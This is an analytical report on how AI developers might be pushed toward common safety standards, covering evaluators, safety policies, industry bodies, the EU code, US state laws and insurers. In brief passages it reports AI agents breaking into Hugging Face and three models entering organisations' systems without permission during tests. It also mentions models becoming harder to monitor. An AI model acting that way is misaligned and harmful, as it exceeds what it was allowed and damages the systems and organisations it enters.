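Evaluators can refuse a developer's money more easily than they can refuse its terms of access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the non-profit takes no payment for its six-week project, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI also approves the staff and decides which models they see. METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive losing a client, but it couldn't examine that client's unreleased models without permission.

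Commercial evaluators may depend financially on the developers they assess. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic thinks evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but says nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

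Developers also have legitimate reasons to control some of what evaluators publish. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before a report appears (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A short delay makes sense for a jailbreak that others could copy, but it makes much less sense for a finding that the company broke its own rules.

Developers' strongest advantage over evaluators may be that they can choose among them. An evaluator that insists on speaking to any employee may lose the work to one that doesn't. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between developers and auditors. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum conditions. If METR, Apollo and others refused to work below such a minimum,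 developers would find it harder to get weaker terms by switching evaluators. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could also require its members to accept the same terms.

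## Industry bodies and joint pledges

A minimum standard for evaluators' working conditions would need an organisation to write it and enough developers to accept it. Developers have already tried something similar for their own conduct. Since 2023, most leading companies have published a frontier safety policy, which describes how the company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. Companies adopted the first of these policies without any legal requirement or outside enforcement.

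### How frontier safety policies spread

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined afterwards. Each promised to publish a policy before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. They also promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

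Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, leaving as many as six of the 20 signatories without one. The number had hardly changed by late 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed 12 policies in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The count is less informative in 2026 because California now requires the largest developers to publish such a document.

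The Seoul deadline probably helped the policies spread. Several companies published theirs within weeks of the Paris summit, so none had to go first alone. Adopting a policy was also easy, since each company wrote its own and could describe what it was already doing. As a result, the policies have similar headings but often very different contents.

### What the policies share

METR looked for nine elements in the 12 policies.

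| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| A plan for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Safeguards on models in use | 11 |
| Internal or external oversight | 10 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

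Every company planned to update its policy, but far fewer described when they would halt development or release. Cohere, xAI and Nvidia set no conditions for halting either, although all three had signed the Seoul commitments.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has to add protection. For its weapons threshold, Anthropic compared what a person with basic scientific training could do with the model and with the online resources available in 2023. Meta considered whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which seems to mean compared with other tools available at the time.

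The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose an attacker's chance of success was 1% with the resources of 2023, is 5% with the models already on the market, and would be 6% with a new one. The new model makes success six times as likely as it was in 2023, but only 1.2 times as likely as it is with existing models. If ten models in a row each had that smaller effect, the attacker's chance would grow about sixfold, but no single model would look very dangerous. But a developer that keeps the old baseline may withhold a model when attackers can get nearly the same help elsewhere.

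Companies also differed in how they measured risk. OpenAI decided whether to release a model based on the risk that remained after safeguards were added. xAI planned to rely on benchmark scores, while Microsoft preferred qualitative judgements because the science was still changing. The policies also focused on different dangers. Ten of the 12 covered cyberattacks in some form, but Anthropic's main thresholds covered only weapons and automated AI research. Fifteen months later, a cybersecurity jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

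### Whether companies kept their promises

The best study of compliance covers earlier pledges that companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may have had good security that they didn't describe, since the scores counted only public information. But customers and competitors can't see undisclosed security either, so they can't rely on this kind of promise.

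Stelling and colleagues assessed the quality of the frontier policies, not whether companies followed them. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and no company scored above 35%. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on each criterion would have scored 52%. Developers could therefore improve a lot by borrowing from each other, but would still fall well short of the criteria.

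A company can also change a safety commitment instead of breaking it. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause is understandable for a company facing competition, but it makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on the behaviour of less careful rivals. If several developers had such clauses, a single careless release could lead all of them to relax their requirements.

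### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), two months before the first frontier safety policy. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders wanted the Forum to support safety research, develop standardised evaluations and build a public library of solutions. The Forum now describes its work as identifying best practices, advancing research and helping its members share information.

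Members that exchange jailbreaks under the Forum's information-sharing agreement have some reason to share what they find, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. They also have a reason to withhold their findings, because a member that only receives reports knows about more jailbreaks than the members that share. If six members each find two serious jailbreaks a month, and five share everything while the sixth shares nothing, the sixth knows about all 12 and the others know about only ten.

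The Forum could exclude a member that never contributed, if the others noticed. But they can't easily tell whether a quiet member is withholding findings or has none, and excluding it would mean losing anything it might contribute later. The arrangement therefore depends on trust between a few security teams, which is easier to maintain among six companies than among 60.

The Forum lets members exchange information and write advice, but it isn't a regulator. It can publish a recommended way to test for biological risks, but a member that ignores the recommendation can still release its model. It also has no authority over companies that haven't joined. Members who are unsure what competition law allows may be cautious about what they discuss.

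### The plan for a Standards Authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before their release. He wanted industry to provide most of the funding, because the organisation would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It could be a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and may punish breaches. Hassabis modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

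OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test the same month, which made common tests seem more urgent. But the break-in also gave another argument to people who distrust the large developers' safeguards. The leading American models' guardrails blocked parts of Hugging Face's investigation, so the company ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

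Nvidia concluded that defenders need open tools. On 27 July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose 37 members included Microsoft, SpaceX and Hugging Face but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google (Raj, *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*). The alliance plans to build and share open-source security software. Although Microsoft belongs to both this alliance and the Frontier Model Forum, companies in the industry now have competing ideas of what they should share.

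The White House drafted an executive order to create a joint public-private regulator. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it failed because it lacked support inside the administration. Both explanations may be right. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

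The three companies were already talking. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates their discussions to before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. By 24 September they had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a list of functions:

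- support for outside testing of models before release
- rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- details of how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accreditation of auditors

The Authority's work on existing promises could fix many of the problems with the frontier safety policies. For example, if the Authority wrote one definition of a dangerous level of help with biological weapons, companies could no longer choose the baseline that suited them. Accreditation might even influence companies that refuse to join, because they might end up with the same tests if most good auditors were accredited and used the Authority's methods.

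The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. Members also disagreed about how to divide the work.

Membership is a bigger problem. The Authority would decide which models count as frontier models, but the planners expected to leave Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round of assessments. Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Cohere's Aidan Gomez accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety.

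The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive. She has the right expertise but also a conflict of interest, because METR would presumably be one of the first evaluators to seek accreditation. The working group hadn't approached everyone on its lists, so the conflict may never arise.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Authority has launched. In September, the founders were aiming to launch it at the end of the year or in early 2027, and they had not explained how it would punish a member that broke its rules. Reports that describe it as already existing trace back to The Information's account of a plan.

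### The White House accord

Five days after that account appeared, six companies signed a different document at the White House. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI, has the signatures of President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that each company should set up:

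1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including its knowledge of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical threats. They should also stop it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
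4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Hassabis's. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the signatories' declaration that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or test, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Two developers could both follow the accord while using different thresholds, different tests and auditors with very different access.

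The accord also has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that when Trump named the agencies that could deal with misuse, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency. The signatories accept that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Even without enforcement, a court might one day treat the accord as evidence of what a careful developer does.

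On 3 December, the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines. CNA reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards. An auditor hired in December could start by learning how the company works, but couldn't yet check whether its controls were good enough. The task force and the companies also haven't finished defining the "critical areas" that the controls should monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already work with outside evaluators, so the December deadline may require little new from them. Companies without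 such arrangements have less than four weeks to find an auditor, so they are poorly placed to judge its quality and have a strong reason to accept whoever is available.

The signatories also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. This would give the Forum a larger role and possibly new participants, since neither Nvidia nor xAI was among its founders or early members. The agreement also suggests that the Standards Authority isn't ready to coordinate the signatories itself.

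### What FINRA has that the Authority lacks

The comparison with FINRA makes the planned Authority sound stronger than it is. With few exceptions, an American brokerage firm that deals with the public must join FINRA, which examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm loses access to most of its business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government regulator, also oversees FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms FINRA has punished. This oversight protects the public from a body that is too friendly to its members. It also protects small firms from rules that their larger competitors wrote to keep them out, which is what Gomez fears.

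A fine deters a developer from skipping a safety test only if the expected fine is more than the developer would save. Suppose skipping a test that would delay a release saves $20 million, and an audit would catch it one time in four. The fine would then have to be more than $80 million. If the only penalty is embarrassment, the company would have to lose more than $80 million from customers leaving. If better audits caught it three times in four, a fine of about $27 million would be enough.

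An industry body without legal powers could still write fines into a membership contract. But a developer that disliked a fine could leave, so the fine could never be much larger than the value of membership. A firm that leaves FINRA has to give up the business, whereas leaving the Standards Authority might mean a few days of bad publicity.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without these powers. In 1984, a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental practices that all its members had to adopt. In the programme's first decade, companies reported their own progress, with no outside audits or real penalties.

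*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared pollution from members' plants with pollution from other companies' plants between 1987 and 1996. It measured pollution by the toxic releases that plants had to report to the government, weighted by each chemical's toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and type of business. Members tended to pollute more than comparable companies to begin with, and they improved more slowly than non-members after the programme started.

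King and Lenox think some companies used membership to hide poor records. Such companies gain the most from the good reputation that membership brings, and if nobody checks, they can get it without changing anything. More careful companies then benefit less from belonging, because the public can't tell them apart from the others.

Later evidence on accidents is more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. A company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Voluntary programmes may therefore work better when they teach companies to avoid their own losses. If so, AI developers' pledges to secure model weights would be more promising than pledges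 to reduce slow, diffuse harms such as flattery by chatbots or addiction to them.

### INPO and the nuclear industry

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the most successful precedent. American nuclear companies founded it in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they feared that another accident anywhere would close all their plants. The title of Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes how the companies saw themselves.

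The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other companies to inspect each plant for about two weeks. It then grades the plant, and the chief executives hear the grades in front of their peers at a private meeting. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. Keeping the grades confidential makes operators more willing to admit problems but prevents the public from checking INPO's work.

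Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, since the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island.

The case of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that INPO needed the Commission. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, with little effect. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's pressure on the company's directors helped force out its top executives only after the closure.

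| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | Rarely, if it deals with the public | In theory, but at great cost | Yes, by leaving the trade association | Yes |
| Who checks? | FINRA's examiners | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | The company itself | An auditor that the company hires |
| What happens after a breach? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | A bad grade, pressure from peers and higher premiums | Very little | Nothing specified |
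| Is there a strong regulator behind it? | Yes, the SEC | Yes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Not for the programme itself | No |

### Which conditions AI developers meet

Like the nuclear companies, frontier AI developers are few and have had a recent scare that affected more than the company responsible. The Hugging Face incident was OpenAI's failure, but it helped bring six companies to the White House. Outsiders can also do serious inspections, at least at Anthropic, where METR's staff have access similar to what INPO's teams have at a nuclear plant.

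AI developers compete with each other more than the nuclear companies did. In 1979, most American electricity companies had a monopoly in their own region, so they could let each other's engineers inspect their reactors without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, so an OpenAI engineer could hardly spend two weeks inspecting Anthropic's work. Developers therefore have to use independent evaluators, who are scarcer than engineers from rival companies and may know less about how frontier models are built.

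AI developers also cannot control who enters the industry. Nuclear plants needed a government licence to open, and INPO covered every operator in the country. The Standards Authority might begin with three companies, without Meta, xAI, Chinese developers or anyone who modifies an open-weight model. If the main danger comes from the least careful developer, excellent behaviour by those three would be of limited help.

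The government does have power over AI developers, as it showed in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic's models. But Anthropic couldn't have avoided those controls by meeting an industry standard, because no such standard existed. A nuclear operator knows that a bad INPO grade may lead to closer attention from the Commission, and that good management makes a shutdown less likely. For the accord to work the same way, developers would have to know which failures lead to government action and which precautions help prevent it.

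## Laws, customers and insurers that push developers toward common standards

The European Union has gone further than the United States in telling developers which precautions will satisfy the government. Its AI Act sets broad duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and a code of practice lists measures developers can take to meet them. Several American states have passed narrower laws. Customers can also refuse to buy from a developer, and insurers can refuse to cover its products.

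### What a developer gains by signing the EU code

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A free, open-source model is exempt from the documentation duties unless it poses systemic risk.

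The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Its signatories must all assess the same four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and large-scale manipulation. But each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, so two developers can follow the same procedure and reach different decisions about similar models.

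Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are mandatory. If a developer signs, the European Commission mainly checks whether it follows the code. As with the code on marking AI-made content, a developer that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance some other way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), it might do this by comparing its own measures with those in the code, and it may get more requests for information and for access to its models. To make that comparison, it would have to study the code anyway. A developer that already follows most of the code can save work by signing.

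Signing may also reduce a fine. PYMNTS reports that the Commission can count commitments under the code in a developer's favour when it sets a penalty. As under the marking rules, the maximum fine for a large company is 3% of annual revenue. For a company with revenue of 30 billion euros, that is 900 million euros, so even a modest reduction could exceed the cost of signing.

### Who signed, and what the Commission has done since

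Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the EU's AI Act. Nvidia, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list either.

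Cohere signed the EU code, although its chief executive accuses the largest American developers of forming a cartel. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting many groups, which may have made it easier for a smaller company to accept than rules written by its competitors.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office expects developers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters another way. If so, the office is using the code to assess even companies that rejected it.

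Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. One covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies seem to have drawn closer attention by staying out of the talks.

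Signatories can still be investigated. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed, for more information about their recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and that three Anthropic models entered the systems of three organisations without permission during tests.

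If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test a model itself, demand changes, restrict the model's sale in the EU or impose a fine. By early December there was no public sign that it had done any of these. Several non-profits, members of the European Parliament and researchers have pointed out in an open letter that the system is weak because its strictest duties depend on what developers report about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, a careless company could sign the code and get the benefits without doing the work, much as some chemical companies apparently did with Responsible Care.

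### Harmonised standards and their delays

The Act gives companies a stronger incentive to follow harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

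Suppose the Commission suspects two developers of testing their models inadequately. If one followed a harmonised standard for testing, the Commission would have to find evidence that this developer's tests were inadequate. The other followed only the code, so it would have to convince the Commission that its tests were good enough. Following the code makes that easier but doesn't create a presumption of compliance.

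No developer of general-purpose models can get this protection yet, because the Commission hasn't asked anyone to write the standards. In May 2023 it did ask for standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, but the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still writing the rest, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

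The EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside other regulated products to August 2028, according to Pala's *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026). It officially gave the missing standards as one reason. Company experts help write these standards, so companies that will have to obey the rules can influence when they start. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards organisations work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

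By the time harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist, the code's signatories will have spent years organising their work around it. They will probably want the new standards to resemble the code, for the same reasons that users stay with an old product in Farrell and Saloner's model.

### State laws in the United States

Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, contrasts the voluntary approach of the American federal government with binding rules in several states.

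| State | Starts | Main requirement | Link to common standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents | The framework must explain how the developer uses national, international and industry standards |
| New York | January 2027 | Duties that closely follow California's | Much the same as California's |
| Illinois | 2028 | An independent compliance audit every year | Auditors will need criteria for judging compliance |

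California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies most of its duties to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that promises in its safety framework to follow a standard can face a penalty for breaking that promise, though the law doesn't require any particular standard. The law therefore gives some legal force to the frontier safety policies that companies previously wrote and enforced themselves.

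It also gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A developer that names an exact test is more likely to break its promise than one that promises "appropriate" testing. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue. A developer that could save $20 million by skipping a test would worry more about its reputation than about the fine.

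Illinois may do more to create common standards, because an auditor can't easily verify that testing was "appropriate". If five developers each define the word differently, auditors have to learn five systems, and customers can't compare the results. Auditors would save time by agreeing on one set of criteria, and developers might accept it to make their audits cheaper. They have until 2028 to agree. New York's law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, will probably have less of this effect, since large developers already have to meet similar requirements in California.

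### Legal protection in return for approval

Some proposals offer developers protection from lawsuits if they meet a standard. A government would license private organisations, usually called independent verifiers, to set safety requirements and check whether developers meet them. A developer that passed would have a defence in later lawsuits over harm from its model. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a version of this for lawsuits over injuries and property damage.

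Suppose a developer's model causes $20 million of harm in an average year, but the developer pays for only half of it because many victims can't prove what caused their losses. Meeting a verifier's requirements would cost the developer $6 million a year and halve the harm.

- Without legal protection, the developer's payments to victims would fall from $10 million to $5 million. It would spend $6 million to save $5 million, so it refuses.
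- With protection that cuts its share of the harm from half to a quarter, it would pay victims $2.5 million. Its total cost would be $8.5 million instead of $10 million, so it accepts.

The public gains in this example. The harm falls by $10 million, and the uncompensated part also falls, from $10 million to $7.5 million.

But the protection also discourages the developer from doing more than the verifier asks. If a further safety measure costs $1 million and prevents $3 million of harm, a developer that pays for half the harm saves $1.5 million and adopts the measure, while one that pays for a quarter saves only $750,000 and doesn't. A liability shield therefore works best when the verifier's requirements are already strict and are updated as new dangers emerge.

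Supporters of independent verifiers argue that these verifiers could hire technical experts more easily than a government agency can, and change their requirements faster than a legislature can change a law. Several verifiers could also compete to find cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety.

Verifiers might instead compete by being lenient, because developers would choose which one to pay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies were paid by the sellers of mortgage investments and gave good ratings to many bad ones. A government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but it might take years to notice the leniency. Suppose a strict verifier's clients together have a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and a lenient verifier's clients have a 2% chance. After five years, the strict verifier would have a 95% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one would have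 a 90% chance. The government would therefore have to inspect how verifiers work, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

California's legislature didn't pass SB 813 in 2025, and none of the proposals in Congress for mandatory audits or evaluations had become law by late November 2026.

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would give developers a different kind of legal protection by preempting, or overriding, some state laws. Developers would have fewer sets of rules to follow, and a single national rule could bring them closer to common standards than several state laws can. But a weak federal rule could also remove stronger state requirements, perhaps including the Illinois audits.

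Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the responsible House committee, has endorsed part of the bill. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that many Democrats consider the bill unacceptable because of its preemption provisions, and predicted that none of the competing AI bills would pass in 2026. Democrats have since won both chambers of Congress, which makes those provisions harder to pass. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs have proposed a federal agency that would set standards and could order the shutdown of a model. Trahan has also published a separate bill on liability.

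### Customers who want proof

A business customer can ask for a safety measure in a contract before any law requires it. Tam advises companies to check whether their contracts with AI developers cover the new safety and reporting duties. In the EU, a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own product can also complain to the AI Office if the model's developer breaks the rules. This gives even a small customer some influence over a supplier that won't negotiate.

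Business demand has already helped one general standard spread. Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have obtained certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate shows that a company assigns responsibility, assesses risks and keeps records. A customer with a dangerous application still needs other evidence, because the certificate doesn't establish that a particular model is safe.

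Governments have more bargaining power than most customers because they buy so much. The US government's FedRAMP programme sets common security requirements for cloud services. Once a provider completes the assessment, other agencies can reuse the results. Providers accept the slow and expensive process because they can't otherwise sell many services to federal agencies. A similar requirement for AI models could persuade a developer that wants government contracts to adopt common standards, even if it cares little about its reputation for safety.

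Many AI customers can't buy the evidence they need. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagine a robotics company that wants a frontier model to write code for robots working beside people. The company has to consider whether the model might secretly put something harmful in the code. It would benefit from a safety case for the model, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the model is safe enough for a stated use. The company could then build that safety case into the argument for its own product. Barrett and colleagues say that frontier developers don't currently supply safety cases to customers.

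### How Appia would pass evidence along

The Linux Foundation's new Appia Foundation plans to divide its criteria into modules, so that each company checks only the parts it is responsible for. When a supplier shows that it meets a module, its customers can reuse that evidence in their own assessments, which the Linux Foundation calls "evidence pass-through".

Suppose a hospital wants software that drafts summaries of patients' treatment. A model maker supplies the language model, and a software platform connects it to medical records. An assessment of the whole system has 40 requirements.

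| Company | What it checks | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Whether the model resists manipulation and how often it invents facts | 20 |
| Platform | Who can see the records, and whether the software logs every change | 12 |
| Hospital | Whether the summaries are accurate for its own patients, and whether doctors review them | 8 |

If 10 platforms use the model and each serves 50 hospitals, it would take 20,000 checks for all 500 hospitals to assess the whole system. With pass-through, the model maker carries out 20 checks, the platforms 120 and the hospitals 4,000, for a total of 4,140. The hospitals also avoid checks they could hardly do well, since few employ anyone who can test a language model for manipulation.

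The evidence is useful only if the customer uses the model much as the tester did. The model maker may have measured how often the model invents facts in short English conversations, while the hospital has long notes in Spanish. A model that rarely invents facts could also leave out a patient's allergy, and the model maker's tests might not check for omissions. If the model maker releases a new version, all 500 hospitals need to know which results still apply. Appia's modules will therefore have to state the conditions of each test as carefully as the result.

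When Appia launched in June 2026, it had published a white paper but was still planning its specifications, which are to include testing criteria and guidance for assessors. Hospitals can't require conformity with the criteria until those are finished. Appia's first members did not include Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, xAI, Nvidia or Mistral.

Some members are large customers, such as Mastercard and Siemens, which could write Appia's criteria into their contracts. Microsoft could have even more influence, because it sells Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. If it asked all its suppliers for evidence in Appia's format, Anthropic would have a reason to provide it even if it never joined Appia. OpenAI hopes that a shared technical language will let institutions in different countries trust each other's assessments, which would save developers from repeating similar tests for each government.

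### Insurers and the price of being uncertified

Insurers can push companies toward a standard by charging less to those that meet it or refusing to cover those that don't. For this to work, companies must first notice that their existing insurance might not pay for AI failures. In January 2026, the data company Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general liability policies to exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability insurance.

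A company whose policy has such an exclusion must bear the risk itself or buy separate cover for AI. An insurer offering that cover needs to tell careful customers from careless ones, but it has few past claims to study. A common standard can partly replace the missing data. Armilla AI, which sells AI insurance, joined Appia for this reason. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, argues that AI systems become more insurable when assessors can use credible, shared criteria. Armilla would benefit if more AI systems were insurable, but the argument is sensible, since an insurer can't compare two customers that tested their systems in completely different ways.

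The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company has combined a standard with insurance from the beginning. Its AIUC-1 standard (2025) sets requirements for AI agents on data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. To get a certificate, a company must pass an audit and technical tests. The voice company ElevenLabs has announced insurance for its agents based on the certificate.

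Insurers have published little about how much a certificate lowers the premium or whether certified companies make fewer claims. The discount has to be large to justify certification on its own. If certification costs $60,000 a year and the premium is $200,000, an insurer would have to reduce the premium by 30% to cover the cost. But if a bank buys only from insured suppliers, and insurers cover only certified ones, a supplier needs the certificate to keep the bank as a customer, whatever the discount.

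Insurers have had this kind of influence in other industries. Fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in the 1890s and whose mark later became common on American appliances. More recently, after heavy losses from ransomware, many cyber insurers required customers to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). In both cases, the insurers had suffered enough losses to know which precautions they wanted, while AI insurers are still guessing about many of them.

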